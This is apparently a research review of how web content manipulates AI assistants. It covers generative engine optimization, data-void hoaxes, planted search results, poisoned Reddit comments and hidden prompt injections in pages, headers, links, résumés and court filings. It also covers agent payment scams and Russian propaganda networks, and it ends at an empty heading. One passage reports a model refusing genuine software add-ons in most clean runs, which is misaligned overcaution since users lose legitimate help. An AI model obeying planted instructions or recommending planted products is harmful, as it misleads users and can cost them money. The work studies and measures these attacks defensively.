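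Another benchmark, SAGEO Arena, included the search step that the original experiment left out. In that test, rewriting the main text of pages to make the model more likely to cite them cut their presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%.

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five GEO methods on real websites. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product, with identical specifications but different descriptions and reviews. One version was the original, and the GEO methods produced the other five. They then asked ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok to rank the six.

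The most effective method was CORE, which repeatedly revises text based on how a model ranks it. Its version came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. Adding statistics, one of the best edits in 2023, won only 5% to 11% of the time. A checking program also flagged all 80 descriptions with added statistics for numbers that the product's specifications didn't support.

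Three aspects of the experiment make CORE's success less impressive. The researchers had tuned its text partly on ChatGPT's own rankings. They rewrote the customer reviews, which an honest seller can't do. They also gave the assistants the page addresses, so the test doesn't show whether a search would have found the pages.

The result also did not hold across page orders or models. With all prices equal, CORE's version came first on Gemini for 82.5% of brands when the pages were shuffled, but for only 23.8% and 28.8% in two fixed orders. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, ranked it last on average and most often put the unedited original first.

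### The hot dog test

A single web page can change what AI assistants say when no other pages compete with it. BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not, though it may just have been slower to find the page.

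This was easy because the subject was a data void, meaning it had so few pages that one or two could dominate the search results. Google's data showed no search interest in it, so nobody had a reason to write about it. Germain's site didn't get much traffic, but no other page competed with it or contradicted it.

Germain also invented traffic police officers famous for Hula-Hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched for them during the conversation, and Google's AI Overview described two of them as real.

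Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider soon tried to win the hot dog title by publishing an article that put herself first, but the AI she tested still named Germain. He thinks this was because other pages had mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article, where he said it was false.

Google's and ChatGPT's answers changed after the hoax was publicized. Gizmodo found that Google's answer was now that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating, and that ChatGPT rejected the claim in response to further questions. The companies may have intervened, or the assistants may have retrieved news coverage of the hoax.

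Germain's test was a demonstration, with no count of how many attempts worked. It shows that a false claim on a personal website can appear in an assistant's answer very quickly, but not how easily someone could do the same for a query like "best laptop", where thousands of pages compete.

### Which models recommend a planted product?

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how planted pages affect an AI agent's answers when they are already in its search results. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a product or service for the attacker to promote for each. When an agent searched, their software returned real Google results with one or three of the top entries replaced by planted ones. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

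They tested 13 models with six kinds of planted content.

| Planted content | Average success rate | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in the page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False claim hidden in the page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim only in the search snippet | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
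| A false authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Visible false evidence worked far better than hidden instructions. Agreement between sources mattered most. In a follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three when the pages seemed independent. Repeating the same page made little difference.

The choice of model mattered even more. Overall success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Price doesn't fully explain the gap, since Google's more powerful Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 21.2%. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

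A planted page's position among the ten results made no significant difference, although rank strongly predicts which pages ChatGPT cites. The two findings may be compatible because a model can easily process ten results, while ChatGPT was choosing from a longer list.

These rates leave out the attacker's hardest task, getting pages to the top of a real search. On the other hand, they also leave out partial successes. Of the answers that didn't recommend the attacker's product despite a false authority and its supporting pages, 15% still shifted noticeably towards it. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, was tested on them and judged the answers, but the pattern held when Chen and colleagues had Claude rewrite the pages, and a second judge agreed on a sample of the answers.

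A suspicious assistant can also reject genuine software. In a smaller test, the researchers asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent program. When the results included planted pages, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented add-on in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. But with no planted pages, Claude still rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases, even though they were genuine.

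### Comments in deep-research reports

An attacker can avoid having to get a new page ranked in search results by writing on a page that searches already return. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied this in deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with sources. They asked three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a subscription.

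Sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages these systems retrieved. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions, so an attacker doesn't need to guess what a user will ask. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 product comparison questions.

The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to one page's snippet, without posting anything online. For each system and topic, they chose the user-written page that had come up most often in earlier runs.

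| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Same, counting only runs that returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 38% to 51%, which is the range in the bottom row of the table. Across all reports, the rate was 22% to 37%.

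AI systems seem more likely to repeat planted content when it is plausible. When the search returned the altered page, an invented alternative to a roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system. For cryptocurrency investments, the range was 0% to 30%.

Longer pages gave little protection against planted text. When the agents received whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three of them, 18% to 31% of all reports named the invented product. The planted text was typically less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

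After an early version of the paper came out, a Reddit community about medical supplements realised it was already a target and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

It's hard to say how well this would work on the products most people use. All three systems tested ran on GPT-4o-mini, a fairly old model, and the researchers didn't test whether moderators would delete the planted comments. They also decided against attacking commercial systems, because that would have meant posting false information on the live web, so they could only count how often those systems cited user-written pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 in OpenAI's version, so Gemini's is probably much more exposed.

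### Self-promotional "best of" lists

The most common real-world version of these tactics is probably a company's list of the best products in its field, with its own product at the top. In *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, a study for the search analytics company Ahrefs, Allsopp (2025) found that "best" lists were the most prominent type of page among ChatGPT's sources, and that some were self-promotional. Germain told Scientific American that ChatGPT cites a self-promotional company list in about 44% of cases, but that figure seems to come from Allsopp's count of all "best" lists, including independent ones.

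Peec AI, which also sells search analytics, used a narrower count and found a much lower number. It examined 232,000 citations across 13,000 lists of software products between December 2025 and February 2026. About 11% of the citations went to lists whose publisher had ranked itself first. The share was 3.6% on ChatGPT and about 10% on both Perplexity and Google's AI Mode.

These figures measure exposure, and an assistant can cite a biased list without following its recommendations. Ray argues in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google now separates the pages it cites from the companies it recommends. A company that ranks itself first may therefore be helping the rivals lower on its list. Makosiewicz (2026) also found in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires* that self-promotion can backfire.

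Even when an assistant recommends a company, GEO may not be the reason. *GEOHunter* (2026) looked at clients of a commercial GEO network, including clinics and supplement brands. ChatGPT named the client in 26% of 27 answers, and Google's AI Overviews did so in 44%. Both named better-known competitors more often, at 59% and 70%. The network's effect can't be determined without knowing how often the assistants named these clients before the campaign.

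Evidence that optimizing pages brings more visitors is similarly thin. Martinez describes a website whose visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after it optimized some of its pages. Visits to the pages it had not optimized also grew 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT. Martinez estimates that optimization increased visits by a further factor of 1.82, but a check using a made-up start date suggested that even this could be chance.

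None of these studies tracked whether users bought a worse product or took bad advice. The closest evidence of harm is a handful of examples. In one, Germain found that a cannabis gummy brand had got AI to describe its products as "free from side effects", which Gizmodo says is untrue. A false health claim like that could hurt someone, but nobody knows how many people saw it or acted on it.

### Is GEO just clear writing?

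Defenders of GEO can reply that much of it is just good writing. Aggarwal and colleagues presented it as a way for small sites to compete with large companies that have far more links. Small companies do have a visibility problem. Martinez cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when asked about them by name, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of its answers to general questions about what to use.

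The best-supported advice is also fairly harmless, because shoppers would want most of what it recommends. In the research Martinez reviews, relevance to the question and a high position in the material the model receives helped most consistently. Clear prices and recent dates helped in some cases. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) scores each method on how useful the resulting answers are, as well as on how visible it makes the page.

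Martinez proposes four conditions for honest generative engine optimization (GEO). The facts must stay true, the evidence must be genuine, the page must not contain hidden commands to the model, and the author must disclose any commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. A company's list of the best products could meet all four if the company stated who wrote it and used real test results.

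Assistants don't reliably favour honest pages. In one experiment with conflicting sources, models strongly favoured pages that closely matched the question, often over pages with signs of credibility such as scientific references. An invented statistic can look as relevant as a real one and is easier to produce. Honest sellers can still benefit from writing clearly, but they may lose to competitors who write just as clearly and invent their statistics.

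## How common are hidden instructions to AI systems?

Hidden instructions to AI systems are rare on the public web. The most detailed scan found them on about one page in 124,000, and far more of them were meant to disrupt or deter AI systems than to win a recommendation. When researchers gave 13 models pages with such instructions, the models followed them in 1.6% of trials. Companies have also put instructions in links, and people have hidden them in résumés and court filings, but nobody has a reliable count of these.

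### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million sites, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. They compiled the phrases by collecting published examples and swapping in alternative words. To find pages that Common Crawl had missed, they also queried Censys and Shodan, which catalogue servers connected to the internet.

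The phrases turned up 31,206 times, but many matches were harmless. For example, a tutorial on prompt injection quotes the same phrases that an attacker would use. The researchers recorded the text around each match and its place in the page, then grouped matches that shared these features. They inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what the harmless ones looked like, and gave closely similar matches the same label. For groups they still couldn't classify, they opened typical pages in a browser. They reviewed the remaining matches individually. They counted a match only if it worked as an instruction to a machine, rather than just quoting or describing one. Two people split the work, and the team cross-checked 200 entries from each person's half.

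This left 15,387 confirmed instances. Of these, 12,075 came from Common Crawl, where 57% of the matches had been false alarms.

The researchers were least careful with HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't show. They counted every match in a header as genuine because ordinary headers have no reason to contain such phrases. The assumption is reasonable, but about half of the confirmed instances depend on it.

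The total also includes many copies. The Common Crawl instances were on 9,676 pages but only 285 sites, or about one site in 87,000. Grouping instructions that shared most of their words produced 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of all instances. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 sites. Another, a request for a story, was on 1,463 pages but only two sites.

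Site operators had planted 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that other people had supplied, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and forum posts. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had also copied a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time.

### What the instructions ask for

| Purpose | Instances | Sites |
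|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by asking for junk output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

The rows overlap because one instruction can have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the two often occur together. There were 2,042 affected sites across all three data sources, so at least 1,617 must have had instructions of both kinds. Many owners who ask for junk output are probably trying to spoil their pages for companies that collect text to train AI models.

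The promotional instructions are the closest to web spam. They are less common than they appear in the table, because 541 of the 542 demands for a citation came from a single site.

About 70% of the instances were in places that browsers never display, mostly headers, comments in the code and structured data meant for search engines. In January 2026, the researchers checked the other 4,608 by loading the pages in a browser. About a third of these instructions were gone. Of the remaining 2,939, 92% were hidden, often by making the text the same colour as the background, as spammers once did with keywords.

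### Why other scans give different numbers

In April 2026, Google published a scan of several Common Crawl snapshots, each containing two to three billion pages. The company searched for phrases typical of instructions to AI systems, used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the document around it, and had people review the results. Google sorted most of the instructions into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and malicious attempts to steal data or delete files.

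The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It found little sophistication and mostly saw individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking.

In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined only the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. She found 7,959 sites that sent a header addressed to AI systems. Of these, 7,271 just pointed to another resource, such as an llms.txt file (a proposed guide to a website for LLMs). Only 30 sites sent an injection attempt, and 22 of those were pranks. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents.

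The totals of 15,387 and 30 differ mostly because the first counts instances and the second counts sites. Khodayari and colleagues found one affected Common Crawl site for every 4.2 million addresses searched, while Andrews found one for every 7.2 million responses. These rates are fairly close, though the comparison is rough because a bigger crawl also includes more pages from the same sites. The remaining difference may arise because Andrews did not search the pages themselves. Google's 32% can't be compared with either figure because it covers only malicious instructions, while the other totals include jokes.

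llms.txt files would be an obvious place to plant instructions, but they contain hardly any. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* found injections in only "a few" of 584,107 files, and Signals Corps found two attempts on 113,457 sites. Perhaps few people bother because these files have so few readers. Common Crawl cites a study in which 97% of them were never requested.

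All three scans rely on Common Crawl, whose crawler can't log in and skips sites that refuse crawlers. They therefore miss most social media, as well as email and private documents. They could also miss cloaked instructions, which a site shows only to AI agents. Andrews found 136 sites whose headers indicated that they had identified the visitor as an AI bot, so some servers already distinguish AI bots from other visitors.

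Text searches also miss instructions inside images, and lists of known phrases miss unusual wording and most other languages. None of the scans looked for false claims that contain no instruction, although such claims worked far better than hidden instructions in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) analyses instructions that the security company Palo Alto Networks detected through its own monitoring. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of them as plain visible text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that fewer than 2% of theirs were visible. Unit 42 also found that 14.2% aimed to destroy data. A security company's monitoring probably picks up more malicious sites than a general crawl does, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to the whole web.

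### How often do models obey?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They picked 100 different ones, each on a real page, and asked 13 models to summarize every page in four formats. They then checked all 5,200 responses by hand.

| What the model received | Obeyed the instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
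| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models followed the instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The three smallest models averaged 8% on plain text, the paper's highest figure, while the larger models averaged between 2.4% and 3.4%.

The researchers think that structured formats lower compliance because they preserve clues about where an instruction came from. HTML shows when a sentence is in a code comment or has been styled to be invisible, but plain text doesn't.

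Part of the difference between formats comes from input length. HTML and full responses are much longer than plain text, and some models ran out of room before they could answer. Excluding the failed trials raises the HTML compliance rate only slightly, from 1.1% to 1.4%. But the small models handled long inputs worst and complied most often, so this correction may be too small. Some instructions may also never have reached the model, because only the full response includes headers and a snapshot can leave out hidden text.

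The two closed-source models flagged the injected instruction in 25% of trials, compared with 5% for the small models. A model that flags an instruction may still follow it, as happened in six cases.

These rates apply to summaries of pages whose instructions were often jokes, so they could be too low for agents facing serious attacks. Andrews cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of a browser agent, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's safeguards and 11.2% with them.

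Whether a model follows hidden instructions also depends on the user's request. In a small test of her own, Andrews put instructions in headers and gave Claude models ordinary tasks, such as checking whether a site was working. The models didn't act on the headers by default. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

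Some companies put their instructions in the user's own message. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* (2026) describes website buttons that open an AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request is to summarize the page and then remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants can save facts and preferences between conversations, so a single click could affect recommendations weeks later. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

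The request in the link appears to come from the user, so the assistant doesn't get the clues that make hidden text on a page look suspicious. The user could read the request in the link or on the assistant's screen, but few people would think to check.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found at least 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of advertising for the assistant to save in its memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools marketed as search optimization for LLMs, so a company can add such a button by installing a plugin.

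Thirty-one companies is a lot for a search limited to links in email. The scan by Khodayari and colleagues found instructions promoting products or other content on only 35 sites. It would probably have missed most of the buttons, because nearly all the instructions it found were commands to abandon the AI system's current task, while the buttons add a request to a task the user wanted done.

Microsoft doesn't say how often the prompts worked. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviors no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot. A saved preference could also have unintended side effects. For example, an assistant that treats a whole website as reliable may give too much weight to comments strangers have left there.

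### Pages that ask agents for money

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two scams aimed partly at AI agents. In one, a website posed as documentation for a piece of programming software. The scammers filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for the software would find it. They used hidden text and structured data to tell the agent that fixing an error required a $3 licence, which it could buy by card or with a small amount of cryptocurrency. The visible page offered human programmers the same fake licence.

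Zscaler, a security company, doesn't report that any real user's agent paid. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price of the licence, so they may have come from earlier scams.

To see whether the trick could work, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it on 26 models with no real money at risk. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had no spending limit and had been told to work independently, so the test shows what could happen with few safeguards.

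The other scam was a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The page contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

Unit 42 had found similar pages in March, including one with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. It also described an advertisement for supposed military glasses with hidden instructions for AI ad-checking systems to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real checking system. Unit 42 and Zscaler both listed a fake running blog designed to make agents buy shoes, and Zscaler linked it to the people behind the software scam, so the number of separate groups trying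 this may be quite small.

### Traps for AI crawlers

Many site owners plant text to detect AI systems or keep them away. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,499 instructions asking any AI reader to include a particular phrase in its response. An employer can put one in a job advertisement and then look for the phrase in applications. Another 598 instructions, on 18 sites, told the AI reader to do something that would reveal it, such as contacting a particular server. These traps can be useful even if few models obey, because a single obedient reply exposes the bot, although a reply without the phrase doesn't show that a person wrote it.

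Because models ignore most planted instructions, some site owners who want to keep AI systems away use traps that work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Google found a page designed to lure AI readers to a second page, which sends an endless stream of text and never finishes loading.

In March 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for many sites, introduced AI Labyrinth. It uses links that human visitors can't see to lead crawlers that ignore a site's crawling rules into a maze of AI-written pages. The pages contain true but irrelevant facts, so the crawler wastes time without picking up misinformation. A visitor that follows several of these links is almost certainly a bot, which helps Cloudflare recognise it elsewhere.

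Site owners who try to stop companies from collecting their work can also obstruct an assistant that fetches one page for one person. Andrews found two sites that sent strings named after Anthropic's test triggers, apparently to make its models stop.

Other messages to AI systems are meant to help. Unit 42's article begins with a visible note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. Google also found a hidden instruction on one site for AI summaries to include relevant context, and considered it harmless.

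### Résumés, research papers and court filings

People whose documents go through automated screening have an obvious reason to hide instructions in them. Web scans capture little of this practice because job applications and papers under review are mostly private. Khodayari and colleagues found just 48 instructions promoting a job candidate, all on public web pages. Unit 42 mentions earlier reports of hidden instructions in résumés, and July 2025 news coverage of scientists who had reportedly hidden them in papers to get positive reviews from AI. A reviewer who gives a paper to an LLM may never see the hidden instruction. It could also plausibly be a trap for reviewers, since it only affects those who delegate the review.

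Courts have produced better-documented cases. In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group filed a motion with hidden instructions in tiny white text. They told any AI system reviewing the motion to produce only output that favoured him. According to Ifrah Law, this was apparently the first confirmed prompt injection attack on an American court. The judge, Walter M. Spader, spotted the text without special software. The filing seemed to have more white space than the man's other documents, according to the court's description, quoted by 404 Media.

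SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that Spader called a plaintiff's use of a hidden prompt injection in a court filing "serious litigation abuse" and revoked the man's right to file electronically. The plaintiff seems to have assumed that the court used AI to review filings, but a person read this one.

Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes two lawyers whom a Brazilian court fined for hiding white text in a petition. The text was an instruction for the court's AI tools to review the petition without challenging it. According to JetStream, a security company, the court's AI tool caught and blocked the instruction, and Spader cited the case in his ruling. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) records a similar attempt in the state of Bahia, where a court's AI system,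 Galileu, also detected the hidden text.

These cases came to light because the attempts failed. If a hidden instruction got someone a job interview or a good review, that person would have no reason to mention it, and the employer or editor might never find out.

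## Do propaganda networks write for chatbots?

At least one large propaganda network looks better suited to programs than to people, but nobody has shown that its operators built it for chatbots. Its measured effect on chatbots is small. They seldom link to its sites, and when they do, the user has usually asked about a claim that hardly anyone else has written about. Chatbots cite Russia's official media far more often.

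### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy pro-Russian material from state media and Telegram channels, machine-translate it and republish it. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reports 150 domains aimed at 49 countries in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) lists 182 web addresses, but many redirect to others, leaving 97 distinct sites.

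NewsGuard says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That number is a yearly rate that the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated from ten randomly chosen sites. Over 48 hours in early 2025, those sites published 2,134 articles, an average of about 213 each. At that rate, the whole network would publish about 20,000 articles every two days and more than 3.6 million a year.

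The estimate is rough. A single Serbian-language site published over half the articles in the sample, and without it the same method gives about 2 million a year. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the other ten combined. Many of the articles are copies of each other.

Hardly anyone reads the sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. At least half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites had eight subscribers or fewer.

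### Were machines the intended audience?

The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded from the network's sites that their most likely audience was crawlers, including those that collect training text for LLMs. It called the technique "LLM grooming". The sites are hard for people to use because they have no search function, their pictures and text overlap, and scrolling often fails. Russia's state broadcaster RT runs a polished website, so pro-Russian operators know how to attract readers when they want them. The network also publishes the same article at dozens of addresses and optimizes its pages for search engines.

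John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard quotes this as a forewarning but gives no evidence that Dougan runs the Pravda network.

The same pattern has other possible explanations. The American Sunlight Project itself suggests that the operators may want to saturate the web so that people meet the claims second-hand, for example through Wikipedia, or to make a claim more believable by repeating it on seemingly separate sites. Old-fashioned search spam would look much the same. The network may also be unsuccessful but survive because software makes the copying cheap and an operator can report huge output to whoever pays for it. The timing doesn't settle the question, because the American Sunlight Project dates the network to February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's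 release, while NewsGuard says it launched in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate from a similar test that April.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
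|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each phrased three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Times asked per chatbot | Once | Eight: four in Manchester, four in Bern |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

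The audits differ much less on links than on repeated claims, which suggests that phrasing and scoring explain a lot of the gap.

For each claim, NewsGuard used a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Some of those requests included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. One leading question asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, although no such ban existed. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and told the chatbot to answer yes or no, which makes it easy for the chatbot to correct the claim. NewsGuard's test is reasonable because real users do ask leading questions, but its report doesn't give a separate rate for each phrasing, so it doesn't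 show how often a neutral question got a false answer.

Differences in scoring probably matter less. Twenty answers cited Pravda while describing "conflicting reports" or an unverified claim. Alyukov and colleagues counted these as not supporting a claim, but NewsGuard might have counted them as misinformation. Adding all 20 would raise the rate from 5% to 10%, though some answers without Pravda links may have hedged in the same way.

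Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links to Pravda. Excluding Copilot lowers the share of answers with a Pravda link from 8% to 2%. Gemini confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but never linked to Pravda.

Both audits have weaknesses. Alyukov and colleagues asked only 13 questions, and most chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time, so the 416 answers contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been public for over a month, and by then chatbots could find articles debunking those claims. NewsGuard had a commercial interest in the subject, because it released its audit alongside a new service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations. Both sets of questions started from known falsehoods, so neither percentage describes what an ordinary user sees.

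### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots link to Pravda because of data voids. Three of their questions covered famous claims that journalists had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers to those questions linked to Pravda. All the links appeared in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers say that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, its links should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

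An article on Ridl, a website about Russia, argues that this doesn't contradict NewsGuard, because disinformation naturally does best on obscure topics. A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing an event, since honest publications have no reason to cover something that didn't happen. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

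The two explanations are compatible, because a data void explains why a chatbot picked a page, while grooming is a theory about why somebody published it. The audits provide evidence about why chatbots pick these pages, but very little about why anyone publishes them.

An October 2026 test by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which monitors online disinformation, shows that chatbots can do badly on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover, such as the supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers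 and Mistral in about 34%. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, the answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

Breaking news can create a temporary gap in reliable information. In October 2026, a Russia-linked fake video falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims.

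### Bigger audits and official Russian media

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, attribute earlier alarming figures on chatbots and propaganda mainly to small sets of questions. They used software to write 6,000 questions, some based on Kremlin propaganda and some on ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for the ordinary news questions. When models presented the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

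Other audits counted sources instead of false claims. For *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, a category that includes official media and covert sites. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the study went to the Pravda network.

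Language made little difference in that study, but Russian wasn't among the languages tested. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, did include Russian. It analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews.

| Language of the answer | Answers citing sources that a hostile state owned or influenced |
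|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

Pravda accounted for 1% of these citations. Most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that don't hide what they are. The citations did not become more common as the election approached, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how assistants choose sources rather than a coordinated campaign.

Their results don't fit the data-void explanation well, because these sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. This is probably because a search in Russian returns many pages from Russian state media, even when good coverage exists in other languages. The answers were generally factual even when they cited state outlets, but the assistants rarely disclosed the outlets' ties to a state.

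A covert source can still get its claims into chatbot answers if it looks respectable. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated the group as a legitimate source, while 52% rejected or debunked them. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers, so the 16.6% rate may be too high for the products most people use.

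### Search results or training data?

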